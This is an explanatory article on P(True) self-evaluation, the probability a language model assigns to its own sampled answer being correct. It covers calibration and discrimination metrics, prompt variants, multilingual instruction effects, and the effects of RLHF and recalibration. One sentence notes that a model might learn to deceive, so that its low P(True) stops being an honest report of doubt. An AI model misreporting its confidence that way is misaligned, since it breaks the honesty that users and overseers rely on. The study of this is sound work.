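# Self-evaluation probabilities: how well language models judge whether their own sampled answers are correct

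## What does it mean for a model to put a probability on its own answer?

P(True) is the probability a language model assigns to "True" when asked whether a specific answer to a question is correct. When the same model wrote the answer, researchers call this self-evaluation and read the probability as the model's confidence in its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) still uses the original definition, but varies the languages of the question, answer and verdict separately.

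One example in the 2022 paper is the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" The model answers, "George Washington was the first president." The experimenter then writes a second prompt that repeats the question, presents that sentence as a proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The model must continue with one of the two letters. If it gives (A) a probability of 0.93 and (B) most of the rest, its confidence in the answer is about 0.93.

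The answer is the model's own because the experimenter sampled it from that model, but nothing in the second prompt marks it as such. Kadavath and colleagues point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell text they generated from text that someone else supplied.

### From next-token probabilities to a verdict

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. After the text "So long and thanks for", the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, a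 program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer produced this way is called a sample, and running the same question again may well produce a different one.

How much the draws differ depends on the temperature, a number that the program divides every logit by before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, so nearly every draw gives the same word. A temperature of 10 flattens the distribution until "all" has a probability of only 0.27 and the least likely token has 0.23. Kadavath and colleagues sampled the answers to be judged at temperature 1, where answers turn up about as often as the model's unmodified probabilities imply.

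P(True) is computed from the model's next-token probabilities, without sampling a token. Jurafsky and Martin use the same method for a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of a sentence. They end the prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. P(True) applies this method to whether an answer is true. The score depends a good deal on the exact prompt and on how the two probabilities are combined. The model's answer is sampled at random, but the score is fixed once the answer and the second prompt are fixed.

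### Four other signals of confidence

There are several other ways to get a confidence score out of a language model, and they measure different things.

The confidence measure that takes the least computation is the likelihood of the answer's own tokens, which the model has already computed while writing. Multiplying the token probabilities penalizes long answers, so *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) takes the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still counts such measures as biased by length, and adds that they split probability between different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly between five phrasings of "George Washington". Each phrasing gets 0.2, although the model has effectively ruled out every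 other president. P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the question is about the content of one phrasing and the other phrasings don't compete with it.

Verbalized confidence is a level that the model writes out, such as "80%" or "I'm fairly sure". It doesn't require access to token probabilities, so it works with commercial systems that return only text. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of getting models to abstain, uses it partly for that reason. Taubenfeld and colleagues showed how verbalized confidence differs from P(True) by prompting models to rate a response as 0 or 1. In one condition they took the written digit as the confidence, and in the other they took the probability of the digit 1, which is P(True) with "1" in place of "True". A model that gives "1" a probability of 0.55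 for one answer and 0.99 for another will usually write "1" both times, so only the probability preserves the difference.

Self-consistency measures confidence by sampling several answers to one question and counting how many agree, without asking the model to judge them. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence in that answer, so if seven of ten samples agree, the confidence is 0.7. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) extends this to any answer, whether or not it is the most common, by taking the fraction of ten samples that agree with it. The method requires generating several full answers instead of one. It also cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time, because the samples agree just as they would if the answer were correct.

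The last signal, P(IK), short for "probability that I know", predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, before it has given an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to produce it. They drew 30 samples per question, marked each one, and fine-tuned the model with an extra output to predict the proportion correct, so a question with 20 right answers out of 30 had a target of two thirds. They describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world (whether this answer is correct) and P(IK) as addressing one about the model, since different models can answer different questions. "Know" is used loosely here, because correct guesses also count. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks at random. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training models to be consistent with themselves,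 describes a similar method in which the model states its expected performance before answering, and a scoring rule compares that statement with the model's accuracy over repeated samples.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. They discriminate if correct answers receive higher scores than incorrect ones, even if the scores are all too high or too low. An example with four answers shows that one property can change without the other. Two of the answers are correct, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The last two columns show the effect of halving every score.

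| Outcome | Score | Squared error | Halved score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.45 | 0.303 |
| Correct (1) | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.30 | 0.490 |
| Wrong (0) | 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| Wrong (0) | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | 0.175 | | 0.231 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has four such pairs. The correct answer scored 0.9 is above both incorrect answers, while the correct answer scored 0.6 is above the 0.2 but below the 0.7, so AUROC is 3/4. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 3/4.

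The Brier score is the mean of (p − c)², where p is the score and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. Halving the scores in the example raises it from 0.175 to about 0.231, close to the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a score of 0.5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to measure calibration alone. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. With two bins that meet at 0.5, the original scores have an ECE of 0.10 and the halved scores 0.20. Kadavath and colleagues instead put an equal number of predictions in each bin. If the four answers are split that way into two bins, the ECE is 0.20 both before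 and after halving. Four answers are far too few for a serious estimate, but the choice of bins also affects ECE in real evaluations. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tests several models on medical examination questions and case vignettes, calls its ten-bin figures descriptive for this reason.

A score can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. Its ECE is the distance between q and its accuracy. If the model is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. The example also shows that comparing models by ECE can mislead. If two models always report 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.3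 and 0.1. The second model looks much better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly.

The opposite combination occurred in the rheumatology study, where a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 separated its correct answers from its errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.811, but was so overconfident that its ECE was 0.331. (The score there was the probability of the option the model selected, not P(True), but the metrics work the same way.) Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Doubling the halved scores in the table restores the originals exactly, but no rescaling that preserves order can put the correct answer scored 0.6 above the wrong answer scored 0.7. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a study of confidence in models that read images, combines AUROC and ECE into one figure for choosing between trained estimators. It gives AUROC slightly more weight, on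 the grounds that deployment mainly requires a reliable ranking.

### Abstaining, flagging errors and choosing among samples

A system can use a confidence score to decide whether to answer, a practice called abstention or selective prediction. It answers when the score is above a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question on. The score can also be used to flag possible errors. In that case the system answers every question, and a person rechecks the answers with low scores. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) applies confidence scores to marking students' answers, with the aim of accepting the machine's grade only where it is reliable.

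A threshold that takes the probabilities at face value depends on calibration as well as discrimination. In the rheumatology study, the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were lower than its actual accuracy. A threshold of 0.90 withheld 37 of its answers to the Spanish version of the examination and 45 to the English version. Of these, only three Spanish and four English answers were wrong, so the threshold withheld 75 correct answers. The ECE values, 0.049 for Spanish and 0.062 for English, gave little indication of this problem. A threshold fitted to past answers with known outcomes would depend less on the absolute level of the scores.

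The score can also be used to pick the best of several sampled answers to one question. Abstention and error-flagging compare answers to different questions, so a score can do well at them just by reflecting how hard each question is. That doesn't help when choosing among answers to the same question, since the difficulty is the same for all of them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and every answer scores 1. It gets the second right once, and every answer scores 0. AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, which is high, but within each question it is 0.5, so using the score to choose an answer is no better than choosing at random.

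A perfectly calibrated score can still fail to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time, with a score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but all answers to a given question get the same score. They proposed a separate measure, within-question discrimination (WQD), which counts only pairs of answers to the same question. P(IK) can't distinguish between such answers either, because it gives one number per question. P(True) can differ between samples, because the model judges a particular answer.

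### The models and tasks of the 2022 study

Kadavath and colleagues studied four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had only been pretrained, meaning they had learned to predict text (850 billion tokens of it) but had no further training as assistants. The researchers looked only briefly at models fine-tuned on human feedback, and warned that some of their methods might not work as well on those. This caveat matters more now, because the chat systems people use have all had further training of some kind.

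For self-evaluation they chose tasks in which the model has to produce an answer of its own:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.
- Lambada, where the model fills in a word missing from a passage.
- Arithmetic problems that a program generated, from single-digit sums to products such as 423 times 740.
- GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, for which the model writes out its reasoning.
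- HumanEval, where the model writes short Python functions.

The first three require answers of a few words or digits and the last two require long answers, and this difference affects the score. Some labels may also be wrong. TriviaQA answers were graded by string comparison, so a correct answer in unexpected wording could be marked wrong.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" was motivated by the goal of eventually training honest AI systems that report their confidence faithfully, which requires that a system first be able to recognize what it does and does not know. The paper's definition of honesty also includes truthfulness, explainability and the absence of deception, but it claims to address only truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. It acknowledges two limits. Its tests could not separate "the truth" from "what humans say", since the models had learned by imitating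 human text. It also did not address the possibility that a system might learn to deceive, in which case a low probability of "True" could no longer be taken as an honest report of doubt.

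## How is P(True) computed, and what moves the number?

The experimenter puts the sampled answer into the True/False prompt and reads the model's logits for the next token. The prompt that Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022 ends with "The proposed answer is:" so that the next token is the verdict. The experimenter keeps only the logits for "True" and "False" (the letters A and B in that prompt) and converts them into a probability.

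If T is the logit for "True" and F the logit for "False", the formula is

P(True) = exp(T) / (exp(T) + exp(F)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − F))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of T − F. With T = 2.0 and F = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and P(True) is about 0.82. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same score because only the difference matters. Equal logits give 0.5, a difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of −3 gives 0.05.

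This formula normalizes over the two options, which matters because the model also gives some probability to other continuations, such as "Yes" or a line break. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.15. The normalized score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The normalized score and the raw probability of "True" are close only if the prompt makes the model nearly certain to write one of the two labels.

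A change of prompt can affect calibration without affecting discrimination. If a new wording lowers T − F by 1 for every answer, the formula gives 0.88 instead of 0.95 for one answer and 0.62 instead of 0.82 for another. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A wording that raises T − F for some answers and lowers it for others can also change the order.

### Letters, words and digits

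Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could judge one answer independently. An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires it to compare the listed options. They first replaced the last option with "none of the above", but accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Asking whether a single proposed answer was True or False worked better. Their fixed prompt put six solved examples before the real question, three True and three False. This was the first prompt they tried, and they did not optimize it.

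Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, reads the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" instead of the letters. A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same word. "True" with a space before it is one token, "True" without the space is another, and "true" may be a third. Phalod therefore exponentiates the logits of all the single-token spellings of "True", adds them up and takes the logarithm, does the same for "False", and puts the two results into the logistic formula. This is equivalent to adding the probabilities of the spellings. If a model's vocabulary has no usable token for the words, the program reads "1" and "0" instead.

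*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* also reads the words, but takes only the largest logit on each side. This can give a quite different score from summing over spellings. If the two spellings of "True" have logits of 2.0 and −1.0, and both spellings of "False" have 0.5, the largest-logit rule compares 2.0 with 0.5 and gives 0.82. Summing gives 0.70 because it counts both spellings of "False". Summing is closer to the definition of P(True), since both spellings of a word express the same verdict.

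Taubenfeld and colleagues replaced "True" and "False" with digits because some of their benchmarks use those words as answers, which seemed to confuse the models. They also appended a sentence to the model's own response, rather than building a new prompt. The sentence, written in the model's voice, says that it will rate its confidence as 0 or 1, and they then read the probability of the token "1". The computer can reuse its work on the response, so the rating requires only about 20 extra input tokens and one output token, compared with the hundreds of tokens in a typical response.

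Their version also differs from the original in having the model judge its whole chain of reasoning, so two samples that reach the same answer by different routes can get different scores. The added sentence is in the first person, which presents the answer as the model's own, whereas the 2022 prompt did not indicate who had written it. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the prompt, the labels and the formula all match.

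### Hidden probabilities and reasoning models

All of these versions need the model's token probabilities. Users can read them from an open-weight model by running it on their own machines. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's, also return them, but that not every system does.

Users who can't see the probabilities can use the written verdict instead, but it is considerably worse at ranking answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured within-question discrimination (WQD), the share of same-question pairs ranked correctly. It was 62.3% for the probability of "1" and 52.2% for the written digit; guessing would give 50%.

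A user can also ask for the verdict many times at temperature 1 and count how often the model writes "True". The share of "True" verdicts is a coarse estimate of the raw probability. If the probability is 0.8, an estimate from 20 draws has a standard error of about 0.09. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 will both usually give 20 out of 20, so this method often can't rank answers whose probabilities are close to 1.

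If a model reasons before giving a verdict, the probability of "True" depends on the reasoning it happens to write, whereas the original score is fixed once the prompt is fixed. Reasoning that ends by rejecting the answer makes "False" almost certain as the next word. The final probability therefore mainly reflects how the reasoning ended, and the model's doubt is more likely to appear as disagreement between runs. If seven of ten runs end in a confident "True" and three in a confident "False", the average is about 0.7, though each run gives a number near 0 or 1. An experimenter who wants one score per answer has to average over several runs, generating the reasoning again for each.

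P(True) can become unreliable when it is read from the first token of a model set to reason before answering. The multilingual study tested this with Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that can reason first or answer directly. The researchers scored the same 34,560 answers in both modes, but always read the logits immediately, before the model could reason. In the reasoning mode, the median P(True) fell from 1.000 to 0.516, and AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572, close to guessing. ECE nevertheless improved, from 0.236 to 0.143, because scores near 0.5 are close to the accuracy of 50.2%. AUROC probably fell because neither "True" nor "False" is a natural first word for a model about to start reasoning, so their logits depend little on whether the answer is correct. Since the model never reasoned, the test doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

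### Why a second question can add information

The same model produces the answer and the verdict, so the verdict can't draw on facts the model lacks. The verdict can still be informative, because the model reads different text when it judges an answer than when it produces one.

A model commits to an answer one token at a time. To multiply 423 by 740, it must write the leading digits first, although they may depend on carries from digits it has not yet written. When it judges an answer, it has the whole number, so it could reject 313,025 from the last digit alone, because every multiple of 740 ends in zero. The complete answer makes such checks possible, but whether a given model makes them is an empirical question. Kadavath and colleagues similarly remark that verification is often easier than generation.

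Asking for a verdict also avoids two problems with scoring an answer by its likelihood, which is split among paraphrases and depends on length. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25, and a six-token answer with 0.8 per token has 0.26, so the two look about equally likely. Averaging per token instead gives 0.5 and 0.8. Kadavath and colleagues averaged because harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions, so a total would partly measure length. P(True) doesn't require this choice because the verdict is a single token however long the answer is.

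### What a consistent model would do

If a model is consistent, its verdicts can add only a limited amount to what its samples already show. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, and the model assigns probability 0.6 to A being right, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. Suppose also that it samples each answer with that same probability. If its verdicts reflect these probabilities too, P(True) is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, which equals each answer's sampling frequency. Ranking the answers by P(True) then puts A first, and a vote over a very large number of samples also picks A.

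A consistent model therefore gains nothing from judging its answers if it can vote on enough of them. If the two assumptions hold and P(True) still picks the right answer more often than a large vote does, the judge must be using information that the generator did not use, or weighting the same information differently.

This inference works only if the vote uses many samples. With only three, voting picks A about 68% of the time, counting a random choice when all three samples differ. A consistent judge picks A whenever it appears, which happens 94% of the time. The judge does much better than the vote even though it has no more information than the generator, because three samples give a poor estimate of the frequencies.

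Both assumptions can fail. Some questions have many right answers. One solved example in the 2022 prompt asks for a celebrated civil rights leader, and a model could consistently give a dozen names a P(True) near 1 while rarely sampling any one of them. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where their larger models often wrote varied solutions that were all correct.

Sampling frequencies can also differ from the model's confidence. A model that gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1 would sample them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The vote would still pick the first answer, but the vote share would overstate the model's confidence in it. Further training can have a similar effect, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earned the most reward,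 as Kadavath and colleagues point out.

When the judge's verdict differs from the frequency, the verdict isn't necessarily better. It may depend on something irrelevant, such as how the question is worded.

### The same answer under instructions in six languages

The multilingual study, published in October 2026 by researchers at Seoul National University, shows how far an irrelevant change can move the score. They varied the languages of the question, the answer and the instruction to give a verdict among English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families.

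The questions came from three benchmarks, with 960 items from each:

- LSQA, a set of questions about the history, geography, culture and celebrities of places where the six languages are spoken.
- MMMLU, a translated multiple-choice examination covering many academic subjects.
- TriviaQA, the trivia set from the 2022 study, translated into the other five languages.

Every model answered every item in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language, which produced 1,036,800 answers. The researchers took the most probable token at each step rather than sampling at random. They then had the model judge each answer six times, once per instruction language, keeping the question and answer unchanged. Differences among the six verdicts can therefore only come from the instruction.

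The labels stayed in English throughout. "True" and "False" are single tokens for all ten models, but most of the models split at least one of the corresponding words in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi into several tokens. In French, reading the first token would usually mean scoring a single letter. English labels keep the measurement uniform, but the researchers acknowledge that using them inside a Hindi or Korean instruction may contribute to the differences they found.

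On average, the instruction language changed calibration (ECE) by up to 0.04 and discrimination (AUROC) by at most 0.02. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese ones the highest. The differences in ECE are small next to the models' mean ECE, which was between 0.27 and 0.37, but they are enough to change which models look better calibrated. When the researchers changed only the instruction from English to the other languages and averaged the results, six of the 45 pairs of models reliably swapped places on ECE, and none did on AUROC. Llama-3.2-3B fell from second to ninth on ECE.

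Scores for individual answers changed much more than the averages. The table gives the scores for two answers in French that human reviewers checked. The first correctly dates the Great Fire of London to September 1666. The second chooses the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about the early division of an embryo.

| Language of the instruction | Correct answer (Great Fire) | Wrong answer (embryo) |
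|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | at least 0.99 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Korean | 0.18 | at least 0.99 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | at least 0.99 |
| Chinese | 0.0001 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | 0.00000003 | at least 0.99 |

At the lowest score for the correct answer, the logit for "False" is about 17 higher than the logit for "True". The researchers chose this answer because it had the widest range of scores among 109 reviewed examples, so it is an extreme case. Still, a model whose verdicts matched its sampling frequencies could not behave this way, because how often it samples an answer doesn't depend on the language of a later question about that answer. In the second example, only the French instruction led the model to reject the mistake, which shows that English is not always the safest choice for the instruction.

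AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA when the requested answer language matched the language of the question or the instruction, but calibration did not improve. Accuracy depended on different things in each benchmark. On the multiple-choice examination, it was 0.198 higher for English questions than for Hindi ones, while the requested answer language made a difference of only 0.026. Bad translations probably explain part of the gap between English and Hindi, since reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi items they checked and in only 2 of the 24 English ones.

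### When the grader is wrong

That gap nearly disappeared when an automatic grader marked the answers. The researchers first used M-Prometheus-14B, a language model that rates answers from 1 to 5, and compared its ratings with their own on 972 answers. On the multiple-choice questions, it accepted 66.0% of the answers, while the human reviewers accepted 37.9%. It accepted 55 answers whose chosen option the reviewer had marked wrong, and it gave the embryo answer in the table full marks. With its labels, the advantage of English questions over Hindi ones would have been 0.038 instead of 0.198, and requests for answers in English would have produced the lowest accuracy instead of the highest.

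For this benchmark, the researchers replaced the grader with a program that compares the chosen letter with the answer key. It agreed with the reviewers about the chosen option in 98.1% of cases, though the reviewers were stricter overall because they also rejected correct options with wrong explanations. The researchers kept the automatic grader for the other two benchmarks, where answers are free text. It was too harsh on both, accepting 5.7 percentage points fewer answers than the reviewers on LSQA and 7.7 fewer on TriviaQA.

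Grading errors distort any evaluation of P(True), since ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all compare the model's scores with correctness labels. Across all the multiple-choice answers, accuracy was 0.658 according to the grader and 0.523 according to the answer key. A model with an average score of 0.85 would appear overconfident by 0.19 with the grader's labels and by 0.33 with the answer key. That difference is more than three times the largest shift in ECE from changing the language of the instruction.

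## When the score says 80%, is the answer right 80% of the time?

In the 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, the scores of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, roughly matched how often its answers were right, as long as the prompt contained 20 solved examples from the task being tested. Without those examples, the scores were badly calibrated. P(True) was typically close to 0.5, although the largest model still gave its correct answers noticeably higher scores than its wrong ones. On arithmetic, almost every sample scored above 0.5, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call the condition without task examples zero-shot, but its prompt did include six generic solved examples.

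The same model had been well calibrated on True/False questions about answers taken from existing tests, so its own samples were harder to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers. Wrong answers that the model generates are fairly plausible to it.

### What 20 examples repaired

In the 20-shot condition, the researchers filled the prompt with randomly chosen examples from the same test. This improved calibration but barely improved AUROC, and it gave the best Brier score on every task. They published the calibration results as curves, without ECE values, so the results can't be compared exactly with later work.

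One plausible explanation is that the examples show the model how often answers to this kind of question are right. That could shift every score in the same direction without changing their ranking, as some changes of wording do. Kadavath and colleagues did not test this. Using the examples also requires someone to mark 20 answers for each new task.

On arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, the smaller models got nearly every question wrong, so they could look well calibrated just by giving every answer a probability near zero. This would also give them a low (good) Brier score. A model that is right 1% of the time and always reports 0.01 has a Brier score of about 0.01, while a larger model that is right half the time might distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones well and still have a Brier score of 0.15.

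Assigning every answer a probability equal to the model's accuracy, p, gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is a useful baseline. The small model does no better than its baseline of 0.0099, so its probabilities add no information about individual answers. The larger model scores 0.15, which is better than its baseline of 0.25.

### What post-training changes

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model looked very badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. For a verdict with two options, this adjustment would turn a probability of 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.993 into 0.88. The experiment did not involve the model's own samples, so it doesn't show that the same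 adjustment would fix P(True). The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

Tian and colleagues studied this question for RLHF models in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). According to *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026), Tian's team found that RLHF damages the calibration of token probabilities, and that the confidence these models state in words is typically better calibrated. That would be a reason to prefer verbalized confidence to P(True) in chat models, but later results are mixed.

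In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) suggest why reinforcement learning damages calibration. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs, and its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead increases the probability of whatever earns more reward, even if the advantage is slight.

Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts pushes its score to 0 or 1. Suppose that answers of some kind are right 60% of the time, and the model writes "Yes" with probability s when asked whether such an answer is correct. If each correct verdict earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s, which is highest at s = 1. The supervised loss, −0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s), is lowest at s = 0.6, the actual accuracy. With reward alone, the best score switches from 0 to 1 where answers are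 right half the time. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in current models, whose confidence stayed near zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one above some threshold. After further reinforcement learning, the jump on TriviaQA came near 50% accuracy.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, in three ways on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The table gives the results for the three tasks on which the model judged its own answers. The score is P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the labels.

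| Training | GSM8K: ECE / AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | TriviaQA with documents: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.069 / 0.773 | 0.255 / 0.829 | 0.158 / 0.863 |
| Supervised | 0.030 / 0.897 | 0.050 / 0.908 | 0.066 / 0.924 |
| GRPO | 0.052 / 0.799 | 0.191 / 0.869 | 0.150 / 0.886 |
| DPO | 0.047 / 0.629 | 0.172 / 0.851 | 0.123 / 0.850 |

Supervised training clearly worked best, improving both ranking and calibration. The training data covered the same tasks as the test and included examples of self-evaluation, so these results don't show how well the improvement carries over to new tasks. Accuracy held up partly because the researchers trained on the model's own correct solutions. When they used the original GSM8K solutions instead, accuracy on that task fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

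The evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. GRPO improved both measures on all three tasks, although the abstract claims that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. DPO lowered ECE on every task and seriously worsened the ranking only on GSM8K. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and an overconfident score. That can't be the main reason on TriviaQA, where GRPO raised accuracy only from 54.2% to 54.4% while ECE fell by 0.064. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that first round.

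Another approach keeps reinforcement learning but changes the reward. Hedna and colleagues describe two examples from 2025, in which Stangel and colleagues penalized overconfidence with a logarithmic score and Damani and colleagues used the Brier score. Both penalties are lowest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.29 if it reports 0.99. The logarithmic penalty rises more steeply, from 0.61 to 1.39. Damani and colleagues cut calibration error by up to 90% on the kinds of questions they trained on. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on unfamiliar ones.

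### Correcting the scores afterwards

Someone with a set of marked answers can also correct the model's scores without changing the model. Temperature scaling does this with one number, t. For P(True), it divides T − F, the difference between the logits for True and False, by the t that makes the marked outcomes most probable. A t above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and a t below 1 moves it away.

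Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, which is a problem when a model is usually wrong. In experiments by Hedna and colleagues, Google's Gemma 2-2B solved 18.6% of the GSM8K problems. Temperature scaling could lower a score above 0.5 to 0.5 at best, still about 0.31 above the model's actual success rate. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down, so it can correct this error.

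Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. It sorts the marked answers by score and averages the outcomes of neighbors that are in the wrong order. The four answers whose scores were halved in the earlier example had original scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method gives both answers 0.5, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With so few answers this overfits badly, and in practice the method needs many more marked answers than temperature scaling does.

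A strictly increasing correction cannot improve the ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order, just as halving the scores did. Temperature scaling of P(True) is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if its slope is positive. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, because it can create ties. In the example, it raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.875 because a pair in the wrong order becomes a tie, which counts as half. That gain is on the data used for fitting, and the correct answer in that pair still doesn't rank above the wrong one.

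A correction can also remove nearly all the variation in a score. Hedna and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, which barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.510). The best temperature, 17.6, put every score between 0.44 and 0.56 and reduced ECE from 0.170 to 0.047. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.021, with scores between 0.56 and 0.61, close to the model's accuracy of 0.576. Like the constant reporter's scores, these are very well calibrated but no use for deciding which answers to check.

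AUROC fell slightly in these tests, to 0.504 and 0.481. The likely cause is the cross-validation, which fitted five slightly different corrections to five parts of the data and then ranked all the answers together. Platt scaling can also reverse the ranking if it fits a negative slope, which happens easily when a score contains almost no information. Hedna and colleagues instead describe such losses as inherent to recalibration.

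### Training stated confidence to match P(True)

Hedna and colleagues designed SECL to improve calibration without marked answers. It uses P(True) to correct a model's stated confidence. This assumes that P(True) is the better calibrated of the two, but in its plain form it often isn't. For Llama 3.2-3B, plain P(True) had an ECE of 0.161, slightly better than the 0.170 of stated confidence. For Phi 3.5-Mini, the figures were 0.248 and 0.251. For Gemma 2-2B, P(True) was much worse, at 0.369 against 0.256.

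The researchers blame a tendency to affirm whatever answer the prompt proposes. To counter it, they also compute P(True) for several distractors, which are alternative answers to the same question. On multiple-choice questions these are the other options, and on open questions the model generates four plausible alternatives. The normalized score is the answer's share of the total:

N(a) = P(a)^(1/τ) / [P(a)^(1/τ) + P(d₁)^(1/τ) + … + P(d₄)^(1/τ)],

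where P(a) is P(True) for the model's answer, P(d₁) to P(d₄) are the values for the distractors, and τ is a temperature. If the model gives all five answers 0.9, the normalized score is only 0.2. If it gives its own answer 0.9 and each distractor 0.1, the score is 0.69 with τ = 1 and 0.85 with τ = 0.7.

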